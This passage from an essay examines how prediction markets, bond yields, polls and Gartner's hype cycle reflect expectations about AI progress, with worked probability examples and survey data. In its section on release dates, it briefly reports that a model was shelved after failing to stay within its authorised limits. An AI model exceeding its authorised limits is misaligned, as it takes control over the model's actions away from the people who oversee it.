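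Platforms can reduce this problem by paying interest on traders' tied-up money. Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in 2024, and Polymarket introduced a 4% annual reward in 2025 for holding positions in selected long-dated contracts. If the trader earns the full 4%, "no" is worth 95 cents to her again. If she earns only 3%, it is worth about 90 cents, so "yes" can still trade at 10 cents, twice her estimate. Anyone who quotes the price of an AGI contract as a probability should check how much holders earn on it and when it ends.

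### Whether the winnings would matter

A bet on transformative AI may also pay out when money matters less, a problem that interest payments can't fix. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, consider the extreme cases in which AI kills everyone, leaving nobody to spend the winnings, or makes everything so abundant that nobody needs them. A rational investor would pay nothing today for a dollar in either future.

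In milder cases, a dollar is worth something after AGI, but less than it would be otherwise. Let *p* be the probability of AGI and *w* the value of a dollar if it arrives, compared with a dollar if it doesn't. Leaving interest aside, a fair price for "yes" is

*pw* / (*pw* + 1 − *p*).

If AGI has a 20% chance of arriving and a dollar would be worth half as much afterward, a "yes" contract that pays $1 should cost 11 cents. The lower value of the payout pushes the price down, while the long wait for it can keep the price too high. Nobody can tell from the price alone how large either effect is.

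Money could instead matter more after transformative AI arrives, if machines do most of the work and the income goes to those who own capital. Maresca (2025) models households that save beforehand because wealth would give them a strategic advantage afterwards. If a dollar were worth twice as much then, the same 20% chance would justify a price of 33 cents.

### AI timelines from interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish looked for traders' expectations in the much larger government bond market, using real interest rates (interest rates after inflation). People have less reason to save now if they expect to be far richer in 30 years, and no reason to save if they expect to be dead by then. Either belief should reduce lending and push up long-term real rates.

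The simplest version of the argument is a standard formula called the Ramsey rule:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*.

Here *r* is the real interest rate, *ρ* is how much people discount the future (including for the risk of death), *g* is economic growth, and *σ* measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption to having much more later. With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, raising growth from 2% to 30% raises the real rate from 3% to 31%.

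In the academic version of the argument, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, define transformative AI as technology that either raises global growth above 30% a year or causes human extinction. For their original calculation, they assumed that if it arrived, there would be a 15% chance of extinction and an 85% chance of 30% growth. They then calculated how much different forecasts should add to the 30-year real rate:

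| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

The US 30-year real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022, and real rates had never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used. They concluded that investors were giving very little weight to transformative AI within ten years. Either such AI was a long way off, or the bond market was badly wrong. They estimated that if long-term rates should have been three percentage points higher, bets against US government bonds could gain about $1 trillion.

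The size of the potential profit is the best argument for taking bond prices seriously, because it gives investors a reason to study AI that a small Polymarket contract does not. But a trader who bets on higher rates faces some of the same problems as one who buys an AGI contract. Prices may take years to correct, rates may first move the wrong way, and the bet never pays if AI causes extinction without warning. Borrowing avoids the last problem. In their example, someone who sees a 50% chance of extinction next year and borrows $10 without interest expects to repay only $5.

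The calculation is also too rough to detect moderate probabilities. The model predicts a real rate of 2.8% if there is no chance of transformative AI, which is 1.2 points above the actual rate. This error is slightly larger than the effect of a 20% chance by 2043. Ordinary events can also hide the effect. The 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022, which Chow and colleagues attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks' policy. Bond prices were therefore, at most, evidence against the shortest timelines.

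The interest rate was also evidence about growth and extinction rather than about AGI as most forecasting questions define it. An AI system could pass every test on the Metaculus list, or even do most office work, without the world economy growing by 30% a year, so an investor could expect AGI by 2030 and still accept a low interest rate.

### Whether better AI should raise interest rates

The evidence that growth and real rates rise together is reasonable but indirect. Chow and colleagues found that higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds tended to precede faster growth in the US, the UK, Australia and Canada. The data go back only a few decades, and the periods overlap. Their later paper adds surveys of inflation expectations from 89 countries and finds similar results. None of these countries has experienced growth close to 30%.

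Evidence on how the risk of extinction affects saving has to come from studies of how individuals respond to changes in their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment increased life expectancy. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both findings support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But someone who fears a catastrophe for everyone may still prepare in case they survive it.

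Another objection, from Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that the effect on saving depends on the kind of growth. If growth brings new products that people badly want, such as treatments for ageing, they may save more to afford them. Yields on inflation-linked bonds can also be misleading. US inflation-linked bonds never repay less than their original value, so if AI made prices fall over a bond's whole life, the quoted yield would understate its real return.

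The most serious objection is about who benefits. Chow and colleagues considered the possibility that only a small elite would become rich, but replied that the wealthy have the most influence on asset prices and that growth of 30% would have to benefit the whole economy. Maresca has since built a model in which this reply fails. According to its abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. Andrews and Farboodi explain that this happens because AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, while those who set the price of safe bonds may expect to consume less.

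A low interest rate could mean that investors don't expect transformative AI, or that they do expect it and fear being left out. Policymakers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, quote Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, who expects AI to raise the economy's normal real interest rate. The Fed's chair, Kevin Warsh, argues that AI holds down inflation and so allows lower rates.

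### What yields did when new models came out

Andrews and Farboodi tested how investors react to major model releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI by looking at US government bonds around 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. The original argument implies that impressive releases should raise yields (the return investors receive on bonds). Instead, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

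They then sorted the releases by whether the median Metaculus forecast for the date of the first general AI system moved earlier or later afterward. The fall in yields was concentrated around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier. They found no significant change around the other 13. The result held when they dropped any single release, but it was weaker over the full six weeks and no longer significant under one of their two statistical tests.

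Andrews and Farboodi interpreted the falls using a simple version of the model behind the interest-rate argument. In that model, the average release would have lowered either investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, by 0.098 points. If the effects of all 30 releases added up, expected growth would have fallen by almost 1.5 points. It is hard to believe that three years of better AI models made investors that much gloomier about growth, and Andrews and Farboodi look for other explanations.

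One explanation is Maresca's account of unequal gains. Another is that AI enriches people who save most of their income, which increases demand for safe bonds. A third is that faster growth would improve the US government's finances. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* found that the ten-year yield fell by 0.066 points in the three days around 17 AI events, and favours this third explanation. But if investors now saw US debt as safer, insurance against a US default should also have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no clear sign of this.

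Estimates of the normal real interest rate have risen by about one percentage point since 2020, which someone following the original argument might take as a sign of shorter AI timelines. Christensen and Rudebusch added up the changes in four of these estimates over the three days around each AI release. Each estimate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over those days, so AI news does not seem to explain the rise. They warn that the sample is short and that investors may absorb the news at other times.

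Bond traders' explanations don't settle the matter. In May 2026, The Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh* cited a Bloomberg report that the AI boom was driving long-term rates up. This could be true even if yields fall when a model comes out, because data centres require heavy borrowing whatever the latest model can do.

These studies are fairly good evidence that investors respond to AI progress. They don't show how to turn a bond yield into a forecast date, because that requires knowing whether good news about AI should raise or lower the yield.

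### The contracts that trade

Contracts that name an AI system or company avoid this difficulty, since everyone knows which outcome pays. Trading in them grew along with prediction markets. Banyan Hill's *The Future Is an Asset*, an investment newsletter, cites Pew figures showing that monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket rose from less than $5 billion in September 2025 to about $24 billion in April 2026. AI contracts were a very small part of this trading, at about $20 million in August 2025.

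The main kinds of contract are bets on which company will have the best model at the end of a month, when a company will release a model, and whether a company will announce that it has achieved AGI. Each covers something narrower than AI progress. OnlineCasinoReports' *Prediction Markets Back Anthropic to Keep the AI Crown in 2026* reported that Polymarket traders overwhelmingly expected Anthropic to lead. They could be right whether all the companies were progressing rapidly or none were. The outcome of a contract on an AGI announcement depends largely on whether a company is willing to use the term.

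Other contracts are about the companies' finances. In early November 2026, Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* had a volume of $319,365 and showed these prices for three of the possible valuations:

| Valuation | Displayed chance | Cost of "yes" | Cost of "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.50–1.75 trillion | 66% | 68.3 cents | 37.3 cents |
| $1.75–2.00 trillion | 18% | 21 cents | 85 cents |
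| $2.00–2.25 trillion | 7% | 11.1 cents | 96.8 cents |

In each row, buying both "yes" and "no" costs more than the $1 the pair pays out. A trader who thinks the third valuation has a 10% chance won't pay 11.1 cents for "yes", and one who thinks it has a 4% chance won't pay 96.8 cents for "no". Anyone whose estimate is between 3.2% and 11.1% has no reason to trade at those prices, and the displayed 7% is the middle of that range. In a thin market, a probability that looks precise can therefore be several percentage points off, even when the contract pays out soon.

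Volume is also easy to misread. It counts every trade, so a few contracts that change hands many times can produce a high volume. The $1.75–2.00 trillion range had the highest volume of any valuation, at $127,216, although its displayed chance was only 18%.

The sites publish trading volume beside each contract, but judging accuracy takes many settled contracts. If a site had one independent contract a month on the best AI model, collecting the 70 results needed to tell a true rate of 10% from one of 20% would take almost six years. Each contract covers several companies, but their results aren't independent, because only one can win.

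### When a few people decide

Contracts on release dates are popular because they end soon and the outcome is usually public. But the date depends on the decisions of a few executives as well as on the technology. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra to the public in October 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that the company dropped the plan in September, after the model had failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits.

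A trader might have given the model a 95% chance of being ready by the end of October and, if it was ready, a 60% chance of being approved for release. Her forecast for a contract on its release would then have been 57%. If she had studied OpenAI's technical progress until she was certain the model would be ready, her forecast would have risen only to 60%. Thousands of other traders could not have helped much, because none of them would have known what the executives would decide.

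When OpenAI shelved the model, the price of a contract on its release would have collapsed. An observer might have taken the drop as a sign of slower progress, but OpenAI held the model back because of how it behaved, not because it was too weak. Such cases may become more common. 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (2026) relays an Axios report from November that employees of both companies feared their most advanced internal models were too powerful to release safely. If companies increasingly withhold their best models, release contracts will reveal less about what AI can do.

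### Trading on inside knowledge

People who run a company's safety tests or attend its release meetings can know a contract's outcome well before anyone else. OpenAI has confirmed that it fired an employee for using such knowledge. According to an internal message in WIRED's report, which Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* quotes, the employee had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades.

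There may have been many more cases. The analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 Polymarket accounts, all on events related to OpenAI, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026). In the most striking case, 13 new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing doesn't prove that employees were behind the accounts, since an outsider might have noticed a leak or copied someone else's trades.

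Prosecutors have also charged a Google software engineer who allegedly made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using confidential data about the year's most popular searches (Fortune, 2026). The CFTC, the US regulator, has filed a civil complaint against him (Arise News). These are accusations, and the bets were about celebrities and search trends, not AI. But they show how much a single employee might gain from knowledge the public doesn't have.

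Kalshi prohibits insider trading. Pollard (2026) reports that it found a video editor for the YouTube creator MrBeast had traded about $4,000 on related contracts with "near-perfect" success. Kalshi suspended the editor and imposed a fine of more than $20,000. For *Companies largely quiet over insider trading on prediction markets* (2026), Semafor asked more than 100 companies and other firms about their own policies, and few had explicit rules on prediction markets. OpenAI was an exception. It had recently updated its policy to ban bets based on confidential information.

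The case for allowing insiders to trade is that they make prices more accurate. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* notes that prediction markets have courted people with inside information and described what they contribute as a "signal". Some companies have set up internal markets to draw on what their employees know. Banyan Hill mentions experiments at Google and Ford, where employees bet on their own company's business, and cites research in which such markets reduced forecasting errors by as much as 25% compared with experts.

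On a public market, however, other traders pay for the insider's information. Suppose "yes" on a release contract costs 40 cents, and an employee who knows that the launch is tomorrow buys 10,000 contracts. Her buying pushes the price up to 80 cents, and she pays 60 cents on average, or $6,000 in total. The next day she collects $10,000. Her $4,000 profit comes from the people who sold to her. People who only watch the price get a better forecast, since its Brier score improves from 0.36 to 0.04.

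The improvement lasts only a day, though. If the contract had been open for 90 days at 40 cents, its average Brier score over the whole period would still be about 0.36. A government or business that wanted three months' warning of a new model would have gained almost nothing. An employee who traded months earlier would help more, but insiders often don't know the date that far ahead, and waiting until they are sure is less risky.

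Insiders can also make prices less accurate in the long run. If ordinary traders suspect that the person on the other side of a trade knows the answer, they will demand a better price or stay away, which widens the range of prices at which nobody trades. An employee with influence over a release might be tempted to delay it to win a bet. Casual traders are the least able to protect themselves, and platforms compete for their business. In August 2026, New York's city council began investigating whether four prediction markets used deceptive advertising, and was particularly concerned about young people, according to CBS News' *New York City probing Kalshi, Polymarket and other prediction markets* (2026).

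### Real money, play money and unpaid forecasts

Chow and colleagues think the case for trusting markets doesn't extend to Metaculus or to play-money sites such as Manifold. Nobody can earn a fortune there by correcting a mistake, so a mistake may last. A fair test of this on AI would collect forecasts from all three kinds of site at the same moment, on questions with the same rules, and compare their accuracy once the outcomes are known. Small differences in the rules can spoil the comparison, as the dispute over Claude Mythos showed.

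Andrews and Farboodi indirectly compare an unpaid crowd with investors. The further the Metaculus date moved towards the present in the period from about three weeks before a model's release to three weeks after, the more long-term yields tended to fall. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, was about 0.5 for ten-year bonds. With six weeks on each side, it was only about 0.15 and could easily have been chance. The two groups seem to react to some of the same news, but this doesn't show which forecasts AI better.

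For distant dates, unpaid forecasts may have an advantage. A Metaculus forecaster who gives AGI a 5% chance can simply enter 5%, while a trader with the same belief might leave a price of 25 cents alone because betting against it would tie up money for six years. But one person who is right when everyone else is wrong barely moves the Metaculus median, whereas on a market that person can keep buying and push the price until their money runs out.

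## How news and hype shape what the public expects

Hype is publicity that raises expectations further than the evidence justifies. It may be more of a problem in polls about AI than in markets, because traders can lose money by believing exaggerated news, and poll respondents have no money at stake.

News should change forecasts, so a rise in expectations after an impressive launch doesn't prove that people have fallen for hype. To prove that, researchers would have to show both that publicity raised people's expectations and that reality then fell short. Most of the available evidence addresses only one of these two points.

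### Attitudes and forecasts

A poll can measure what people think about AI without predicting anything. In July 2023, YouGov asked 1,001 US voters whether they agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war, and 70% agreed (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the poll is good evidence that a large majority of voters agreed with the statement.

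A voter who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and one who puts it at 60% could both agree that reducing the risk should be a global priority, so their agreement is not a forecast. Voters also didn't have to rank AI against other problems, so some of them may think a dozen things should be global priorities.

The result depends heavily on whom pollsters ask. When the Harvard Undergraduate Association asked 273 Harvard undergraduates in 2024 whether they agreed with the same sentence, about 40% did. The year and setting also differed, but a 30-point gap is a good reason to be careful with headlines about what "people" think of AI.

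A poll becomes a forecast when it asks for a date, a number or a probability that somebody can later check. The Forecasting Research Institute asks its LEAP public sample such questions. In one case, AI had already passed the public's median forecast for the longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 before the survey closed. If hype had inflated that forecast, it should have been too high. This is only one question, though, and the experts' median was barely higher.

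People who follow AI closely may overestimate how much the news affects everyone else. AI Digest's respondents expected far more Americans to call technology the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The share hardly rose, although AI companies' revenue grew much faster than the respondents had expected.

### Gartner's hype cycle

The best-known description of how expectations rise and fall comes from Gartner, a company that advises businesses on technology. It publishes graphs that place technologies along a curve with five phases, which Gartner defines roughly as follows:

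1. **Innovation Trigger:** a breakthrough or product launch gets people talking.
2. **Peak of Inflated Expectations:** more people use the technology, but there is still more hype than proof.
3. **Trough of Disillusionment:** the excitement fades as early users report poor performance and low returns.
4. **Slope of Enlightenment:** early users see some benefits, and others begin to understand how to use the technology.
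5. **Plateau of Productivity:** more users benefit, and the technology becomes mainstream.

The height of the curve represents expectations. According to Gartner, technologies often take three to five years to complete the cycle, and some never do.

Generative AI, which produces text, images or code, seemed to follow the curve at first. It was at the top of the peak in 2023 and close to the trough a year later, according to THE Journal's *Cloud AI Slides to Rock Bottom in Gartner 'Hype Cycle'* (2024). It had reached the trough by the 2025 edition. BigDATAwire (2025) links this to practical problems inside companies, only 43% of which told Gartner their data was ready for AI. By then the excitement had moved to AI agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. Gartner (2025) put them at the peak.

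Gartner's publications differ on where AI stands in 2026. In January, Gartner (2026) expected AI to stay in the trough all year, and CIO Dive quotes its analyst John-David Lovelock as saying that expectations "won't get lower than they are this year". Gartner's 2026 graph for generative AI splits the field into 30 technologies. Digital Today reports that none had reached the plateau, though coding assistants and tools for making videos or summarising text were already on the slope. Gartner's *The 2026 Hype Cycle for GenAI* (2026) calls large language models the most mature of these technologies and forecasts that assistants such as ChatGPT will reach the plateau soon.

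In September, Gartner's Japanese branch put "frontier AI" at the peak, according to the Japanese technology news site ITmedia (2026). The term refers to the most advanced models from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These models are also generative AI, so a journalist in 2026 could cite Gartner to say that much the same technology was at the peak, in the trough or on the way to the plateau.

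Spending on AI is expected to keep growing during the trough. In its January announcement, Gartner forecast that worldwide spending would rise by 44% in 2026, to $2.52 trillion. It later raised the forecast to 49.5%, or $2.7 trillion, according to TechCentral.ie's *Gartner expects global AI spending to grow by 49.5% in 2026*. Lovelock attributes this to companies becoming wary of ambitious new projects and mostly getting AI through software they already use. Gartner (2025) had described generative AI features as ubiquitous in such software and noted that they cost more.

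### Whether technologies follow the curve

The evidence for the hype cycle is weak. In *The hype cycle model*, Dedehayir and Steinert (2016) searched Gartner's own technology databases for the pattern and found inconsistencies with Gartner's reports. They still suggested looking for peaks, disappointments and recoveries, but with existing models of how technologies develop and without assuming that every technology goes through the same sequence. In *8 Lessons from 20 Years of Gartner Hype Cycles*, the venture capital firm Icon Ventures compared 20 years of Gartner's graphs with what happened and concluded that Gartner had predicted it "not that well."

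Gartner even moved one technology backwards, placing cloud AI services on the slope in 2023 and at the bottom of the trough in 2024. THE Journal quotes Gartner's explanation that many new services based on generative AI had arrived and customers were having trouble with their reliability, capacity and cost. The explanation is sensible, but the model is hard to test if a technology can go backwards, drop out or stay in one phase for years, because almost any history then fits the curve.

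Prospect's *Escaping the tech hype cycle* warns against reading the graph as a promise that every technology will eventually succeed. This reading appeals to companies because it lets them describe a bad product as one that hasn't reached its plateau yet. Anyone who looks back only at successful technologies will also find that most recovered from their disappointments, because the ones that didn't recover are left out.

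Gartner offers the graph mainly to help businesses avoid buying a technology too early or giving up on it too soon, and a rough warning that people often expect too much at first may be enough for that. Some of its claims are also precise enough to check. In the 2024 edition, Gartner predicted that generative AI would reach the plateau in two to five years, so by 2029 at the latest, although Gartner itself will judge whether it has. In October, Gartner (2026) predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027. At the time, 17% of organisations had deployed agents, and more than 60% expected to do so within two years.

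None of this helps much in predicting what AI systems will be able to do. A company can be disappointed in a chatbot because the company's own records are disorganized, and a better model may not help. METR's highest 80% time horizon doubled in the spring of 2026, during the year Gartner had assigned to the "trough of disillusionment." Someone who had taken "disillusionment" to mean slower technical progress would have made a bad forecast.

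### Four ways publicity could distort forecasts

Model launches are the most obvious candidate for an influence on public expectations, because people tend to overestimate the importance of whatever they have just seen. Early reports can also be wrong about how much a model has improved. For example, some reports compared GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score with an older model's score from a different harness, which overstated the improvement by about 37 points.

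It is less clear that launches affect regular forecasters in this way. The Metaculus date for the first general AI system moved closer after only 17 of the 30 model releases that Andrews and Farboodi studied. If each release had been equally likely to move the date in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur more than half the time. Some of the 30 were minor releases, and forecasters probably expected many of the others. Still, if every launch excited Metaculus forecasters, the date should have moved closer more often.

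**Company leaders** are harder to discount, because they know things that the public doesn't. They also have products to sell and money to raise. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and then hears the head of an AI company say that it will. If he would say this with a probability of 90% when it is true and 70% when it is false, the listener's estimate should rise to

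(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7) ≈ 24%.

A listener who ignored the speaker's incentives might raise their estimate to 50% or more. But his statement is only weak evidence, because he would probably have made it whether or not it was true. Warnings from AI leaders need similar care. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the sentence about extinction that YouGov used in its poll, so publicity from AI companies isn't always optimistic.

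Using a chatbot could raise or lower people's expectations of AI. A person who gets a fluent answer to a legal question may conclude that AI can do a lawyer's job, while someone who sees it make a silly mistake may dismiss the technology. Employees who mostly encounter AI as a simple feature of their office software may have little idea of what the best models can do. Researchers could test how use affects expectations by giving randomly chosen people a month's access to a leading model and comparing their forecasts with those of people who kept their usual tools. Asking existing users what they expect is much less informative, because enthusiasm may be why they started using AI.

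A change in who takes part can move a crowd forecast even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose 55 members of a forecasting site expect a milestone in 2027 and 45 expect it in 2030. The median is 2027. If 15 of the optimists lose interest and leave, 40 people still say 2027 but 45 say 2030, so the median jumps by three years. A famous launch could move the median earlier by attracting enthusiastic newcomers. Real forecasts are more spread out, so the jumps should be smaller, but turnover on Metaculus is high, and a graph of the median doesn't show whether forecasters changed their minds or different people took part.

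### Before and after a talk at Harvard

Kestin and Soares measured how one event affected people's estimates of AI risk. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone. After the talk, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

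The audience answered the same questions on their phones before and after the event. For the main question, they estimated the probability of AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", assuming companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%. About 180 people attended, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89.

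The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The paper summarises this as a rise from 50% to 70%, which makes the effect sound larger than it was. Under this method, a change from 59% to 61% would count as 20 points because it crosses into the next range. The mean, calculated from the middle of each range, rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people, 54 of the 89, didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

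People who knew less about the subject changed their answers more:

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One person had heard nothing about the arguments before.)

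The result for experts comes from two people who lowered their estimates, so it could easily be chance. The trend across the other groups is more convincing, and it fits the idea that newcomers' views on AI are easy to change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found this when it replaced percentages with odds. But people rated their familiarity only after the event, and an hour of discussion may have changed how much they thought they had known.

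The study had no control group, and some people may have raised their estimates because they thought this was the expected answer after such a talk, even though the survey was anonymous. Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, but a replication by researchers with no stake in the argument would be more persuasive. They could survey half the audience only before the event and the other half only after it, and hold a second event with a speaker who thinks the risk is small. If that speaker lowered estimates by as much as Soares raised them, the main lesson would be that audiences tend to move towards the view of whoever they have just heard.

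The share of attendees who were "very" or "completely" confident in their estimates also rose, from 17% to 28%, and those who had raised their estimates tended to gain more confidence. Kestin and Soares rightly see this as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but a persuasive bad argument would have the same effect. Nobody knows the right answer, so the survey can't show whether the estimates became more accurate. Nobody asked the audience again a month later to see whether the changes had lasted.

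The audience's estimates depended more on who came to the event than on what they heard there. Before Soares spoke, the audience's mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among the 1,321 AI researchers who answered a similar question in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. The researchers weren't told to assume that companies would be unimpeded, and they could enter any number, so the two results aren't strictly comparable. But the 34-point gap is more than five times the change during the event. This suggests that on a forecasting site whose members choose to join, a news story could affect the crowd forecast more by attracting certain people than by persuading existing members.

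### Whether the public's expectations have risen

If hype mainly inflates the expectations of people who know little about AI, the public's forecasts should rise faster than the experts'. LEAP allows a rough test, because in the summer of 2025 and again in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI's impact on society by 2040. Respondents divided 100% among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity is level 8 ("century"), agriculture is level 9 ("millennium") and the rise of humans is level 10 ("epoch").

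| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public started with the lowest expectations and raised them the least, by 0.07 levels. This is equivalent to the average person moving 7% of their probability up by one level. The gap between the public and superforecasters doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64 levels. Superforecasters, who have a reputation for caution, changed their minds the most. In 2025, the largest group of them (38%) thought AI would most likely be a technology of the decade, but by 2026 the largest group (43%) expected a technology of the century.

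The simple version of the hype theory does not hold over these nine months. Hype may have affected experts and superforecasters instead, since they read more AI news than most people. But they also had a lot of real progress to react to, and superforecasters had reason to raise their estimates after doing so badly on AI in the 2022 tournament.

The public's forecast may have changed little because many people did not follow the news, or because they heard as much about AI's failures as about its successes. Publicity may also have had most of its effect before LEAP began, since ChatGPT had been available for more than two years. In that case, the public's forecast of 7.18 could already have been too high in 2025. Nobody can check this until 2040, and even then people may disagree about whether AI has turned out more like electricity or credit cards.

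Loss of participants could also have affected the results. The changes for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 who answered both surveys, so newcomers can't have caused them. LEAP has about 400 people in those two groups, so roughly a third are missing from the comparison. If those who found AI less important also lost interest in the surveys, the people who remained may not be typical. The institute gives no matching number for the public, so a change in who responded could have affected the public's average.

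The changes in the other groups were also modest. Of all participants in the comparison, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one. If these percentages refer to the 264, about 40 people moved up that far and 29 moved down. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance more than one time in five. The average also reflects smaller changes, so its rise may well be real, but most panelists hardly changed their forecasts in a year of rapid progress.

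The public is also less positive about AI. The institute asked about its effects in the US over the next 20 years:

| Respondents who expect | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A somewhat or very positive impact overall | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People to become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People to become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

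In the survey, 58.3% of experts expected people to get better at making difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. Another 39% of the public expected people to get worse. If advertising by AI companies had shaped the public's views, the public would probably have been more optimistic. But alarming news could have had the opposite effect, and the survey can't separate the two influences. It also measured attitudes, so it can't show whether the public or the experts will turn out to be right.

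### Why a Metaculus date moved later

Metaculus forecasters have become less optimistic on at least one question. Between August 2025 and July 2026, their median date for "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. AI systems improved on nearly every benchmark over the same period.

Much of this change could have happened without forecasters changing their minds about AI, although it looks like a crowd recovering from hype. As time passes without the event, forecasters can rule out the earlier dates, and the median of the remaining dates is later. Suppose the crowd thought in August 2025 that the event was equally likely to happen in any month, given that it hadn't happened before. A median of April 2027 meant an even chance within 20 months. Eleven months later, with no event, the crowd should still have given it an even chance within 20 months, which would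 put the median in March 2028. That accounts for 11 of the 16 months, leaving five to explain.

Nor would the lack of an event have been a surprise. On the same assumption, the chance of getting through those 11 months without it was

2^(−11/20) ≈ 68%.

The calculation favors the crowd. If forecasters expected AI to improve, they should have thought the event more likely with each month that passed, so the median should have moved back by less than 11 months. More than five months of the shift would then need another explanation.

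The resolution criteria may well explain why forecasters moved the date back. The question requires a single system that can, among other things, learn an old Atari game, and companies have little reason to try this. Whenever nobody tests an impressive new model on the game, forecasters have another reason to think the date depends on more than ability, so they could have become more optimistic about AI and still moved the date back.

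Turnover could also have contributed. Because Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, an optimist who stopped updating in 2025 would count for less by 2026. Metaculus could check how much this matters by calculating the median for only people who forecast at both times, as the Forecasting Research Institute did with LEAP's experts. If that median moved back by much less than 16 months, turnover would explain part of the difference.

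There may still have been a real loss of confidence, with expectations too high in early 2025 and then falling, much as Gartner's curve would suggest. But LEAP's experts and superforecasters raised their estimates of AI's impact over nearly the same period, so any disillusionment wasn't general. The two results are compatible, since someone can expect AI to transform society by 2040 and also doubt that anyone will work on Montezuma's Revenge before 2028.

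### How to detect an overreaction

Researchers can look for hype in forecasts without knowing what people read. Someone who expects to raise her forecast soon should raise it now, so if forecasters use their information well, their future changes should be unpredictable. In particular, a rise after a launch should not tend to reverse a few weeks later.

This also limits how much a probability should move in total. Let *p*₀ be the first forecast on a yes-or-no question, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on the later ones, and the last one the outcome, 1 or 0. When the changes are unpredictable, their squares add up, on average, to the expected squared distance between the first forecast and the outcome:

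average of Σ(*p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁)² = *p*₀(1 − *p*₀).

For a question that starts at 30%, the squared changes in the forecast should add up to 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on average. Suppose a crowd goes from 30% to 60% after an exciting launch and back to 30% when the excitement fades, then repeats the cycle after another launch before the question resolves No. Counting the final drop to 0%, the forecast moves 30 points five times, so the squared changes add up to 5 × 0.09 = 0.45, more than twice the expected amount.

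One such question is weak evidence, because a sensible forecaster sometimes receives good news followed by bad. If the total were this high across a hundred questions about AI, it would be strong evidence that forecasters overreact. A total well below expected would suggest that they react too slowly, which would fit the benchmark forecasts that turned out too low.

The test can't be used to separate hype from other causes of unnecessary movement. The median also shifts when people join or leave a site, and small trades can move a thin market, so researchers would have to follow the same people over time. They would also need many resolved questions, preferably from several years, because a single launch can move dozens of AI forecasts on the same day.
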